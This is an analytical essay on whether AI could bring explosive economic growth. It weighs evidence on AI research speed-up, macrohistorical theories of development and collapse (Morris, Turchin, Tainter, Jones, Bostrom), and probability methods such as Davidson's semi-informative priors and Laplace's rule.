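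In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Cotra, now at METR, who read the report to mean that Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. But a doubled pace is not necessarily self-sustaining acceleration, which would continue even if computing stopped growing. A new method can also speed up progress without any feedback. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), for example, finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

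Employees' estimates of their own productivity are much higher than any measured speed-up of research. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. If a 12-fold gain in productivity came with a 1.9-fold gain in the pace of progress, either the estimates are far too high or something other than staff time limits research, and both are probably true to some extent.

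There are good reasons to distrust such estimates. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing and its reliance on people's judgements of their own speed, which are hard to make accurately. METR's experiments with programmers found far less benefit. In early 2025, AI made tasks take 19% longer. In a later round, METR (2026) estimated that returning participants worked 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. That round probably missed some of the largest gains, because it left out developers and tasks that may have benefited most. Both rounds also tested older models than the ones Anthropic's staff were rating.

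People also disagree about how much more productive researchers would have to be to double the overall pace of progress. Anthropic thought it would take gains about ten times as large as the fourfold gain its staff had reported. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that making researchers work five times as fast would be enough. The first view implies that computing and experiments already limit research severely, and the second implies that they don't yet. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

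### From faster AI research to faster growth

Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research might not speed up the economy much. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI systems improve algorithms, from broad abilities, which are useful across the economy. The acceleration requires only the narrow abilities, so AI could advance quickly in mathematics and software, where computers can check the answers, while improving slowly at work that depends on scarce data or physical trials.

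In one survey, nine out of ten executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. That is far from explosive growth, but the executives were describing AI that assists workers, whereas models of explosive growth assume AI that replaces them. Forecasts of AI's effect on output also differ mainly because they assume different kinds of AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* finds that high forecasts assume human-level AI that improves itself, while low ones consider only recent models and gradual adoption.

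The historical record supports one part of the argument for explosive growth fairly well. Growth sped up while higher output led to larger populations, and the acceleration ended after that link broke. A similar feedback is reasonable to expect if machines could do the work of the people that extra output no longer adds, although premodern data are too poor to show how strong it would be.

Most of the argument depends on a separate assumption, that machines can replace people. Every machine so far has needed people for some essential task, so there is no historical data on how output grows when machines don't need people. The steady growth of the past century is good evidence about partial automation, but it can't show whether the last tasks will be slow to automate, as Jones and Tonetti's model implies, or will be automated soon after the others. Someone could accept all the historical evidence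 and still reasonably expect either 3% growth or 30%.

Experiments could settle part of the question sooner. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, then compare their progress. If extra AI researchers achieved little without extra computing, the software feedback would be weak. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* points out that the evidence so far comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release. The experiments would measure substitution only in AI research, not in the farms, hospitals and building sites that would also have to change before the world economy could grow by 30% a year.

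## Social development, cycles and collapse

Many macrohistorians measure something other than economic output, and some study decline as closely as growth. Their work is relevant to AI because forecasts of faster growth usually assume that societies will not collapse before achieving it.

### Morris's index of social development

The archaeologist Ian Morris built an index of social development to explain why Western countries came to dominate the world. *Social Development* (Morris 2010) defines the term as a group's ability to master its physical and intellectual environment and get things done. Morris stresses that a higher score doesn't make a society better or happier.

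Morris's index has four components: energy capture per person (food, fuel and raw materials), organisation (measured by the size of the largest city), war-making capacity and information technology. On each component, the society that did best in 2000 gets 250 points and every other society gets points in proportion, so the maximum total for 2000 is 1,000. Americans each used about 230,000 kilocalories a day in 2000, so one point represents about 920 kilocalories a day. Morris scores only the most developed part of each region, which for the West was Britain in 1800 and the United States in 2000.

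| Year | West: kilocalories per person per day | West: energy points | East: kilocalories per person per day | East: energy points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 38,000 | 41.30 | 36,000 | 39.13 |
| 1900 | 92,000 | 100.00 | 49,000 | 53.26 |
| 2000 | 230,000 | 250.00 | 104,000 | 113.04 |

According to Princeton University Press, which published Morris's 2013 book on the index, the West was ahead for about 90% of the time since the ice age, and the East from about 550 to 1750.

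Morris rejects the idea that living standards hardly changed before 1800. People can eat only so much, but their use of fuel, clothing and building materials grew over millennia. He estimates that energy capture in the Western core rose from 4,000 kilocalories per person in 14,000 BCE to 38,000 in 1800, more than ninefold. In Roodman's series, income per person grew only about 1.4-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1500, partly because his figures cover the whole world. But if Morris is even roughly right, premodern growth in the leading regions involved much more than a rising population. He admits that the early scores required constant guesswork, so they are no better than the population figures for estimating how growth accelerated.

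### Ceilings, and two outcomes for 2100

Morris thinks farming societies ran into a limit on energy, at about 43 points on the index. Agrarian empires failed to exceed it for nearly 2,000 years, until British entrepreneurs learned to turn the heat of burning coal into motion. Rome reached the limit in the first century CE and Song China around 1050, and both then declined. The Eastern and Western cores were level at 43 points again in 1771, when the West moved ahead for good. Western development had also stalled earlier, at about 24 points around 1300 BCE, and then declined.

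In his account, development creates the forces that undermine it. Neighbours adopt the core's techniques and become rivals, growing populations strain resources, and long-distance contact spreads disease. A society that has reached a ceiling must make a fundamental innovation or decline.

Morris expects both East and West to reach at least 5,000 points by 2100. He sees two possible outcomes, which he calls the Singularity (here, a merging of human and machine intelligence) and Nightfall (a global collapse). Reaching 5,000 points would be an enormous change, but it would require little acceleration. Scores would have to grow about 1.6% a year to rise from 1,000 to 5,000 in a century, compared with at most 1.4% a year between 1771 (43 points) and 2000 (at most 1,000 points). Americans have used less energy per person since 2000, so most of the increase would have to come from the other components,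 probably information technology.

### What the index measures

Kenneth Pomeranz (2011), one of the historians Morris argues against, reviewed Morris's work at length in *How Big Should Historians Think?*. He accepts that a crude index is better than none but thinks Morris's index measures power rather than social development. An empire could defeat its neighbours without giving its own people a better life.

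His more damaging criticism is about the scale. Modern weapons and computers are so far ahead of anything earlier that no society before 1770 gets even one point for war-making or information technology. Energy therefore makes up 75–90% of most preindustrial scores. The 6% difference in energy between East and West in 1800 is worth more than four times the points the West gained in war-making between 3000 BCE and the age of Napoleon. In Pomeranz's view, the index measures little more than energy use for most of history.

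Energy use is also only a rough guide to what people can do with energy. Canadians use twice as much per person as the Japanese, and North Koreans almost twice as much as Filipinos. Morris tests his results against errors of 10% and 20%, both larger than the East–West difference in 1800. Such errors are much too small to explain the rise after 1800, but they make the exact date when one region overtook the other unreliable.

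Pomeranz finds the idea of a hard ceiling plausible but unproven. Historians can identify a ceiling only after a society has stopped growing, and just two societies declined at 43 points. The earlier halt at 24 points seems to have had social causes, not a physical limit on energy. So there may be only one past case that resembles a modern society facing a limit on resources. He also doubts that a society must collapse if it stops developing.

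Morris's theory makes both an acceleration and a collapse easier to take seriously, but it can't show which is more likely. AI would help avert a collapse only if it removed whatever limit the world faces. More computing power would do little for a society whose main problem was environmental damage, unless people used it to reduce that damage.

### Seshat and the single dimension of complexity

Peter Turchin, who trained as an ecologist, took a broader approach with a large team of historians and archaeologists. Their database, Seshat, records features of past societies in a standard form, with references and notes on disagreements. For *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* (2018), Turchin, Currie and colleagues coded data on 414 polities, from independent villages to empires. They chose three areas in each of ten world regions and recorded every polity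 there at hundred-year intervals. The earliest data are for 9600 BCE and the latest for 1900.

They combined 51 variables into nine characteristics: population, territory, size of the largest city, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing and record-keeping, kinds of texts, and money. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of measures that captures the most variation. If the nine characteristics were unrelated, one combination would capture about 11% of the variation. The best combination captured 77.2%, and all nine characteristics contributed about equally to it.

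The team also tested whether the pattern held across regions. They left out one region at a time, estimated the relationships from the other nine, and used them to predict the missing region's scores. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the typical result was 0.91 for North America, 0.70 for East Asia and 0.08 for Southeast Asia, which had only eight polities to predict.

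About 3,700 of the 21,000 values were missing. Dropping every incomplete case would have removed nearly half the sample, so the team predicted each missing value from the polity's other characteristics, added random error, and repeated the procedure 20 times. This method could exaggerate how closely the characteristics are related, because it uses those relationships to fill the gaps. But the test across regions used only complete cases, so the predicted values can't explain its results. However, complete cases come disproportionately from later and better-known societies.

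Missing data caused a much more serious problem in 2019, when members of the team argued in *Nature* that belief in moralising gods appeared after societies became complex. Bret Beheim and colleagues showed that the team had treated missing evidence of such gods as evidence that there were none, and that the result depended on this choice. The team retracted the paper in 2021. The retraction doesn't undermine the main finding of the 2018 study, which had explicitly rejected that shortcut, but it shows how much a result from Seshat can depend on how researchers handle missing data.

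Many of the trajectories show long periods of little change, then a sudden rise. This pattern is weaker support than it first appears for the view that history moves in jumps, because a flat line may just mean that the team had no evidence of change, and sampling once a century makes gradual change look abrupt. Declines were also common, though some don't show up because a large neighbour immediately took over the area. Societies also often kept writing, coins and other tools after their states shrank, as Italy did after the fall of Rome.

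Seshat gives reason to expect that a very large change in one part of society would be accompanied by changes in government, infrastructure and the use of information. It is much weaker evidence on whether AI could cause such a change, because the study stops around the time of industrialisation and correlations among the nine characteristics don't show which came first.

### Turchin's theory of political instability

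Turchin is better known for structural-demographic theory, which builds on work by the sociologist Jack Goldstone. The theory explains why periods of political stability tend to end. In this account, a surplus of workers holds wages down while output grows. The gains go mostly to employers and landowners, so more people become rich or can afford an elite education, but the number of powerful positions grows much more slowly. Disappointed aspirants turn against those in power, and some organise the discontented poor. Meanwhile the state's debts rise and the public trusts it less, so it becomes less able to buy off opponents or suppress them.

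Turchin combines the three pressures in a Political Stress Indicator:

$$\Psi = M \times E \times S$$

*M* measures popular distress and people's capacity to mobilise. It rises when wages fall behind output per person, and when more people live in cities or are in their twenties. *E* measures competition within the elite, and *S* measures the state's debts and loss of public trust. Because the three are multiplied, a 50% rise in each makes their product about 3.4 times as large. A solvent and trusted government can keep stress low even when wages are falling.

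In 2010 Turchin forecast that instability in the United States would peak around 2020. Time reports that he used records of American unrest from 1780 to 2010, along with wages, inequality and national debt. He had also noticed that political violence peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, which by itself suggested another peak near 2020.

In *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, Turchin and Korotayev (2020) checked that forecast against an international archive of political events and found that anti-government demonstrations and riots had increased dramatically in the United States, Britain and several other western European countries. Turchin (2020) explains that they began this work in January 2020, so neither the pandemic nor the American protests that summer prompted it. The attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 came after they published.

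This is better evidence than a fit to past events alone, because Turchin published the forecast ten years ahead. But he also helped to judge it, and he had not set a precise threshold for success. The increase in every country examined could mean that the same pressures were building everywhere, or that something else, such as social media, made protest easier to organise. A stronger test would check whether countries with higher predicted stress had larger increases.

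Orlandi and Turchin (2025), in *A Structural-Demographic Analysis of Japan*, count the 2010 forecast as a success and say the theory has also explained instability in about 20 past societies. The researchers already knew the outcome in most of those cases, so these explanations should count for less than the forecast.

If the theory is right, AI could cause unrest that disrupts its own adoption. Systems that replaced workers would push wages down relative to output, and systems that replaced lawyers or managers would leave more educated people competing for fewer positions. Faster growth could ease the pressure on state finances by raising tax revenue. Turchin told Time that crises typically last five to fifteen years, which is long compared with the AI take-off in most forecasts. But unrest need not stop growth. Industrialisation continued after revolutions spread across Europe in 1848.

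### Why complex societies collapse

The best-known general theory of collapse is Joseph Tainter's, in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). According to the summary in Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009), societies solve supply problems by becoming more complex, for instance by adding officials, infrastructure, armies and colonies. These investments bring high returns at first, but the returns shrink as societies add more, and societies that can't cut their overheads eventually collapse.

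Rome is Tainter's main example. Its early conquests paid for themselves through plunder, but the treasure ran out while the provinces still needed soldiers and administrators. Emperors reduced the silver in their coins and raised taxes, until many subjects gained little from supporting the empire.

The falling returns in Tainter's theory of collapse differ from those that growth economists find in research. If ideas get harder to find, growth slows, but people keep the ideas they already have. In Tainter's theory, past investments also need constant upkeep, so a society can become worse off even if it adds nothing new. AI would reduce the risk of collapse if it made administration, maintenance and defence cheaper. It would add to the risk if societies came to depend on it as another expensive system that was hard to give up.

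Jared Diamond puts more weight on environmental damage, such as deforestation and soil loss. Luke Kemp, in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), blames inequality and domination. He argues that rulers extract more and more from everyone else, which weakens the state until war, disease or a change in climate brings it down. Kemp also thinks many people became healthier after an empire fell, because they no longer had to support it.

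Some of his evidence comes from a 2023 study he wrote with Marten Scheffer and others. They applied survival analysis, a method for studying deaths and mechanical failures, to hundreds of premodern states. A state's risk of ending rose steeply for about its first two centuries and then levelled off, so something seems to weaken states as they age. The study can't show what that is, since debt, inequality, complexity and environmental damage could all build up over two centuries. A state can also end without its society collapsing, as when a conqueror or a new dynasty takes over and most people go on farming the same land.

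### From regional collapses to a global economy

Every collapse in the historical record was regional. Other societies survived, kept many of the techniques that the collapsed society lost, and eventually overtook it. Large regional declines may still have affected world population. Han China broke up in 220, the Roman Empire went through a long crisis in the same century, and in Kremer's series world population did not grow between 200 and 400. The data are poor, but they suggest that simultaneous declines could halt world growth for centuries without reversing it.

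A global economy differs from separate regional economies because its parts can fail together. Suppose there are ten regions, each with a 10% chance of collapsing in a given century. If the risks are independent, the chance that all ten collapse in the same century is one in ten billion. If the regions are so tightly connected that one collapses only when all do, it is 10%. Real economies are somewhere in between, and connections also help, since a region with a failed harvest can import food. The record of regional collapses shows that complex societies are fragile, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a global collapse is.

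Kemp thinks a modern collapse would be far worse than earlier ones because states now have nuclear weapons and few people could feed themselves without trade. Bostrom considers a permanent collapse unlikely, however, because he finds it hard to think of a plausible disaster that people would survive but that would stop them from ever rebuilding an advanced civilisation. Morris's account suggests one difficulty, since if coal was the only way past the pre-industrial ceiling on social development, survivors would have to industrialise after earlier generations had mined the most accessible deposits. But they would inherit books, machines and scrap metal from an industrial civilisation, an advantage eighteenth-century Britain lacked.

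### Stagnation without a disaster

Growth could also fade without any crisis, because population is likely to shrink. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Charles Jones, 2022) shows that in the usual equation for invention, technology approaches a maximum if the number of researchers falls by a fixed percentage every year. Technology keeps improving even if their number only stays constant.

Let *g* be technology's current growth rate, *η* the rate at which the number of researchers shrinks, and *β* = 1 − *φ* the degree to which ideas get harder to find. If researchers don't duplicate one another's work, technology eventually reaches

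$$\frac{A_{\infty}}{A_0} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta g}{\eta}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

times its present level. With *g* at 1% a year, the formula gives these multiples:

| How hard ideas are to find | Researchers decline by 0.5% a year | Researchers decline by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| No harder over time (*β* close to 0) | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| Somewhat harder (*β* = 1) | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Bloom's estimate (*β* = 3.1) | 1.9 | 1.6 |

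If population fell by 1% a year, Bloom's estimate implies that all future progress would raise productivity by less than 60%. Jones calls this outcome an "empty planet" because living standards level off while the population shrinks towards zero. If population kept growing, living standards could rise without limit.

The model does not account for a rising share of people becoming researchers, which could delay stagnation for decades, especially as more people in poorer countries get the chance to do research. World population is also still growing. A population decline would have to last for centuries, and during that time groups with high birth rates would make up a growing share of the population, as Hanson expects.

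AI matters more in this theory than in any of the others here. In Jones's model, growth eventually stops without AI, whereas economists often compare an AI-driven acceleration with steady growth of about 2% a year. Jones mentions AI as one reason his result might not come true. Machines could make a difference without causing explosive growth. If human research effort fell by 1% a year, machines that made up for the loss would be enough to keep technology improving, though the model is not evidence that such machines are possible.

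### Bostrom's four long-run outcomes

Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into four groups. The first is extinction. The second is recurrent collapse, in which advanced civilisation keeps failing and recovering. The third is a plateau, in which technology levels off at or somewhat above its present level. The last is posthumanity, a radical change in the human condition, such as much longer lives, a vastly larger population or control over what people experience through their senses.

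The time horizon matters because two of these outcomes are hard to sustain. For a cycle of collapse to continue, every new civilisation must collapse before it achieves a lasting breakthrough, and no collapse can kill everyone. If each cycle has a 5% chance of ending in extinction or a lasting breakthrough, the chance that the pattern is still going after 100 cycles is about 0.6%. However, Bostrom notes that the cycle could last for ever if the chance of leaving it fell quickly enough.

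He thinks a plateau is slightly more likely to last, since a very stable government with powerful surveillance might prevent change. But he finds the possible causes of a plateau unconvincing. Physical law doesn't seem to rule out a posthuman condition. Technical difficulty would have to block every route to one, including biotechnology and AI. And if people chose to stop, every country would have to stick to that choice for tens of thousands of years.

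Jones's model adds a cause of technological stagnation that Bostrom didn't consider in 2009. Technology could level off because there are too few people to improve it, even if nobody chooses to stop and no law of physics prevents further progress. This could plausibly last for centuries, but a permanent plateau would require birth rates to stay low in every surviving group, which is much harder to believe.

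Extinction and posthumanity both become more likely over longer time horizons, because extinction is irreversible and a posthuman civilisation might rarely revert. This does not mean that they are equally likely or that either will come soon. Bostrom separates the claim that a transition to posthumanity would be abrupt from the claim that it would happen within a few decades, and slow growth could also lead there eventually. In his scheme, an AI-driven acceleration mainly changes how soon humanity leaves its present condition. It could also change which outcome humanity reaches, since he lists superintelligent machines both among the most severe threats to human survival and among the possible means of reducing other threats.

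## How much a few past transitions can tell us

Bostrom doesn't say when his four outcomes might happen. One could estimate the chance of another great acceleration this century from a theory of growth, but economists disagree about which theory is right. The alternative is to count past transitions, but only those to farming and industry are large enough to qualify.

### An argument from ignorance

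Davidson argues, without relying on a theory of growth, that another acceleration is worth taking seriously. An economist in 5000 BCE could have ruled out annual growth of 0.3% because nobody had ever seen it above 0.03%, and one in 1750 could have ruled out 3% for the same reason, but both would have been wrong. Anyone who doesn't know why growth rose in the past should therefore hesitate to rule out another rise, and Davidson thinks 120 years of steady growth is too short a period to change that.

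Davidson calls this attitude the "ignorance story". People who hold it neither expect explosive growth by 2100 nor dismiss it. He uses it to show the limits of some objections to explosive growth. For example, Roodman's model fits the period before 10,000 BCE badly. That is a reason to distrust its forecast of an explosion, but not a reason to be confident that growth will stay near 2%.

The recent pause in acceleration is harder to dismiss. World growth also did not accelerate between 200 BCE and 1000 CE, but output grew only 1.7-fold in those 1,200 years. World output has grown 5.4-fold since 1970 without any acceleration in growth, and output at the frontier has grown 10- to 15-fold since about 1900. Measured by how much the economy grew, this is by far the longest pause on record. Davidson takes it as a sign that the old trend has broken, at least for now.

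He also changed Roodman's model so that growth in one period depends partly on growth in the period before. This moved the median date for growth above 30% from 2043 to 2082 and widened the 80% interval from 2034–2065 to 2035–2870. Both models use only past output, so a modest change in assumptions can add eight centuries to the range.

The argument from ignorance is sound, but it doesn't establish how likely explosive growth is. Someone who doesn't rule it out could give it a 1% or a 40% chance.

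### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to estimate the prior probability of a related event, the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, for no more than a person would cost. A prior is the probability someone assigns before looking at detailed evidence. Davidson based his on little more than the effort that had gone into AI research, its failure to produce AGI by the end of 2020, and the record of comparable projects.

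He started from a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose all you know about the sun is that it has risen on each of *N* days. Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and assumed that every value of that chance was equally likely at the outset. The probability of a sunrise tomorrow is then (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). More generally, it is

$$\frac{\text{events} + 1}{\text{trials} + 2}$$

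This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

Researchers founded the field of AI in 1956, so by 2020 they had gone 64 years without building AGI. From this record, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. Davidson rejects this result because the rule also implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year and 91% within ten. The ten-year figure also changes with the assumed length of a trial, even though AI research is the same in each case. It is 83% if each trial lasts two years instead of one, and 99% if each lasts a month.

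His solution is to replace the 50% with a more realistic chance of success on the first trial. If that chance is 1/*N*, and he keeps one imaginary success, then after *n* failures the chance on the next trial is

$$\frac{1}{N + n}$$

A long run of failures is weak evidence if there was never much reason to expect quick success. With *N* at 300, for example, 64 years of failure reduce the annual chance of AGI only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%.

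Davidson used four reference classes to choose the chance for the first year:

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | Above 1 in 3,000, perhaps 1 in 300 |
| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 |
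| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 |

The limit of 1 in 130 comes from counting past transitions. Davidson assumed there had been two transformative developments, and that the chance of one in any year was proportional to that year's technological progress. He considers such developments only somewhat informative because few, if any, past developments were comparable to AGI.

He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. He then considered counting trials by growth in the number of AI researchers or in computing power, both of which were rising quickly. This raised his central estimate to 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible for 2036. He deliberately left out what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving, so these figures are a starting point for a forecast, and a forecaster in 2026 has a great deal of evidence to add.

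A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a LessWrong post about the method, called it "useless" because AI research has no clear first trial whose chance of success anyone could estimate. In his report, Davidson treats the trials as a convenient way to spread probability over the total effort that AGI might require, and argues that a different method with the same inputs would give similar results. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it means the results depend almost entirely on the inputs, which he admits are highly subjective.

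### Counting centuries or doublings

We can also apply Laplace's rule directly to the great transitions. The calculation below is only an illustration, because the rule has the faults Davidson identified and two events are a very small sample.

If there have been two transitions in the 120 centuries since 10,000 BCE, the chance of another in any given century is (2 + 1)/(120 + 2), or about 2.5%. But on Roodman's figures, world output has doubled about 15.5 times over the same period, which makes the chance 3/17.5, or about 17%, per doubling. If the world economy grows by 3% a year, it will double about three more times by 2100, and the chance of at least one transition by then is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%.

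The table repeats the calculation with a start in 1 million BCE, when Roodman's figure for output was about a thirtieth of its level in 10,000 BCE:

| Unit | Trials so far | Chance per trial | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centuries since 10,000 BCE | 120 | 2.5% | about 2% |
| Doublings since 10,000 BCE | 15.5 | 17% | 43% |
| Centuries since 1 million BCE | 10,020 | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| Doublings since 1 million BCE | 20.5 | 13% | 35% |

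Counting in doublings of output rather than centuries changes the answer more than twentyfold, even though the two transitions are the same. The start date greatly affects the number of centuries but has little effect on the number of doublings, because early humans lived through thousands of centuries in which output hardly grew.

Choosing either unit means assuming something about what causes transitions, so neither is the natural one. Counting centuries makes sense if transitions depend on outside events that are equally likely in any century, such as a change in climate. Counting doublings makes sense if people find new ways to grow by trying things, and people in a larger economy try more of them. But a doubling in the Stone Age took thousands of years, which gave people much more time to experiment than the roughly 25 years a doubling takes today. Counting doublings also makes the forecast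 depend on how fast the economy grows. If the world economy grew by only 1% a year, it would double about once by 2100, and the chance of a transition would fall from 43% to 17%.

Davidson ran into the same problem when he considered the view that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BCE. If every year counts equally, they have failed about 7,000 times, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 0.2% almost regardless of the other inputs. So he gave ancient years less weight. The years from 5000 BCE to 1956 count as 168 modern years if he weights them by population, 220 by economic growth and 139 by technological progress. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, all three weightings give about a 3% chance of AGI by 2036.

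These weightings are more sensible than treating all years alike, but they assume that transitions come from human activity. A transformative development with a constant 1 in 130 chance of arriving each year, the limit in Davidson's table, would have about a 44% chance of arriving by 2100. Counting doublings gives almost the same figure, but the two results do not independently confirm each other, because both methods measure time by progress.

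### Why steady growth must end too

Karnofsky argues in *This Can't Go On* that 2% growth can't last very long by historical standards, so forecasters who expect it to continue may not avoid these difficulties either.

An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles about every 35 years and is 10<sup>70</sup> times as large after roughly 8,100 years. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10<sup>70</sup> atoms, and people couldn't leave it in that time without travelling much faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support more than one economy the size of today's world economy. Karnofsky also cites a calculation that energy use growing by 2.3% a year would match the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

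But economic value isn't a quantity of matter. One reader of *This Can't Go On* on the Effective Altruism Forum found the link between output and atoms unclear. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky addresses the objection that creativity could keep improving life without using more material. In another discussion of the post, he concedes that the limit on output per atom is an intuitive judgement and that nobody knows enough to rule out exceeding it.

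The concession barely weakens his argument, because exponential growth soon reaches even a much higher limit. If each atom could support 10<sup>20</sup> times as much value as he supposed, growth at 2% could continue for only about 2,300 more years. His conclusion fails only if value per atom has no limit.

Karnofsky infers that this is probably one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries there will ever be. If he is right, the growth people now regard as normal is exceptional compared with both the past and the future. It could end in stagnation, catastrophe, or explosive growth that reaches the limits sooner. An economy that doubled every year would reach them within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach them within about 20 years.

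The argument doesn't show which of these will happen, or when. Steady growth until 2100 would cover about 1% of the 8,100 years. If 2% growth were equally likely to end in any of the next 82 centuries, the chance of it ending in any given century would be about 1.2%. Karnofsky's argument rules out steady growth for ever, but hardly any forecast of 2% growth for this century depends on that.

### Objections to counting transitions

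Laplace's rule treats trials as independent once their common chance of success is fixed, but the industrial revolution depended on the agricultural one. If both were stages of a single process, they may count as only one event. Laplace's rule then gives 11% per doubling instead of 17%, and about 31% by 2100. The dependence could also raise the estimate, since each transition may make the next more likely. Counting the separate origins of farming as extra cases would not help much, as they probably had a common cause. Hanson's ratios between growth modes have the same weakness, because they come from a short sequence in which each mode grew out of the one before.

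Another objection is that forecasters can choose a reference class to suit their conclusion. Farming and industry are on the list because growth rose after them. Someone could also list general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers, neither of which raised long-run growth at the frontier. With no successes in two trials, Laplace's rule gives the next such technology a 25% chance of raising growth, but that figure comes mostly from the imaginary observations that the rule adds. Davidson tries to reduce the problem by using four classes, some of which raise his estimate and some of which lower it. He also checks that his method doesn't predict too many breakthroughs when he applies it to ten technologies at once. He says he chose the four classes because he could get some sort of limit or estimate from each, not because they were the most relevant. He also says that a reasonable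 person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

Only an industrial society has economists who study growth over 10,000 years, so they were bound to find at least two transitions in their past, however rare transitions are. This makes the record a poor guide to how often transitions happen. This selection effect is less of a problem for the claim that growth can rise, which needs only one example.

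A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, used observer selection to argue for earlier dates. If the number of people interested in when AI will arrive grows exponentially until it arrives, most of them live shortly before then, so someone who is interested now should expect AI to arrive soon. But this assumes that the interest ends with AGI. If it peaked and faded because AI disappointed people, most of those interested would live near the peak, and they could reason the same way and be wrong.

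The philosopher Karl Popper raised a more general objection in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, because predicting a discovery would mean having already made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history the way astronomers predict eclipses. He also distinguished laws from trends, which depend on particular conditions. Even a very old trend can end quickly when those conditions change, as the acceleration of population growth did.

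Popper's argument is convincing about the content of discoveries but weaker about their frequency. Researchers at AI Impacts estimated, without knowing any of the proofs, that an unsolved mathematical conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. Forecasters who don't know how AGI will be invented can likewise give a probability that someone will invent it. However, they have to assume that the conditions behind past discoveries will continue, and Popper was right that the past trend can't establish this. The same objection applies to forecasts of another century of 2% growth.

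### Forecasts of acceleration and their results

People have been extrapolating accelerating progress for more than a century. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the idea to the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 he proposed a "law of acceleration", based on how quickly coal production was doubling. He later extended it to human thought, and in 1909 he predicted that progress would come to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2025 incomes in the most advanced economies were still growing at about their usual pace. Adams gave no measure of thought, so we can't check whether recent progress in AI makes his date roughly right.

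Other authors listed milestones and measured the gaps between them. Roodman describes an early list by François Meyer, who in 1947 dated upswings in human development to 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 and 1750. The gaps are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, each roughly 40% as long as the one before. If the pattern continued, the next upswing would have come around 2010, and infinitely many more would follow before 2200. Because there are only four dates, changing one could move these forecasts by centuries.

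The inventor Ray Kurzweil drew up a much longer list, running from the first chemical structures through life, brains and human technology. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, growing quickly and then levelling off, but argues that each gives way to one with a steeper curve, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. He expects human and artificial intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s, an event he calls the singularity.

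A basic weakness of milestone lists is that people know more about the recent past and can divide it into more events. Karnofsky notes that 553 of the 654 pages in Isaac Asimov's chronology of science cover the years after 1500, although the book begins in 4 million BCE. He thinks discovery really did speed up, but accepts that such books may favour recent events. A list that became more detailed towards the present would show acceleration even if important events had occurred at a constant rate.

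Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of Kurzweil's data, draws the opposite conclusion from it. He argues that anything subject to competition eventually reaches a limit, so Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of a large S-curve for endless exponential growth. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the curve will take to level off. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so we can't tell from the data who is right until growth slows.

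Modis's method has also failed. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population. As Fisher and Severini point out, the figure for the United States has since reached about 92%. Modis had presented the forecast as rough, but the error shows how hard it is to locate a ceiling before growth reaches it.

Kurzweil's economic forecast was more specific. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), published by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares it with what happened. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year, and that any recessions would probably be short and shallow. From 2002 to 2024, growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, during a housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. The recession that began in 2007 was the deepest since the 1930s.

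In his 2024 book, Kurzweil acknowledged that measured productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s. He attributed this largely to free digital services, whose value national accounts leave out. For example, he estimated that social media was worth over $1 trillion a year to American users, equal to about 5% of US output in 2019. Spread over the preceding 15 years, that would add about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, too little to make the forecast accurate. FAI adds that if AI's benefits take the same form, they will produce little of the tax revenue some people expect.

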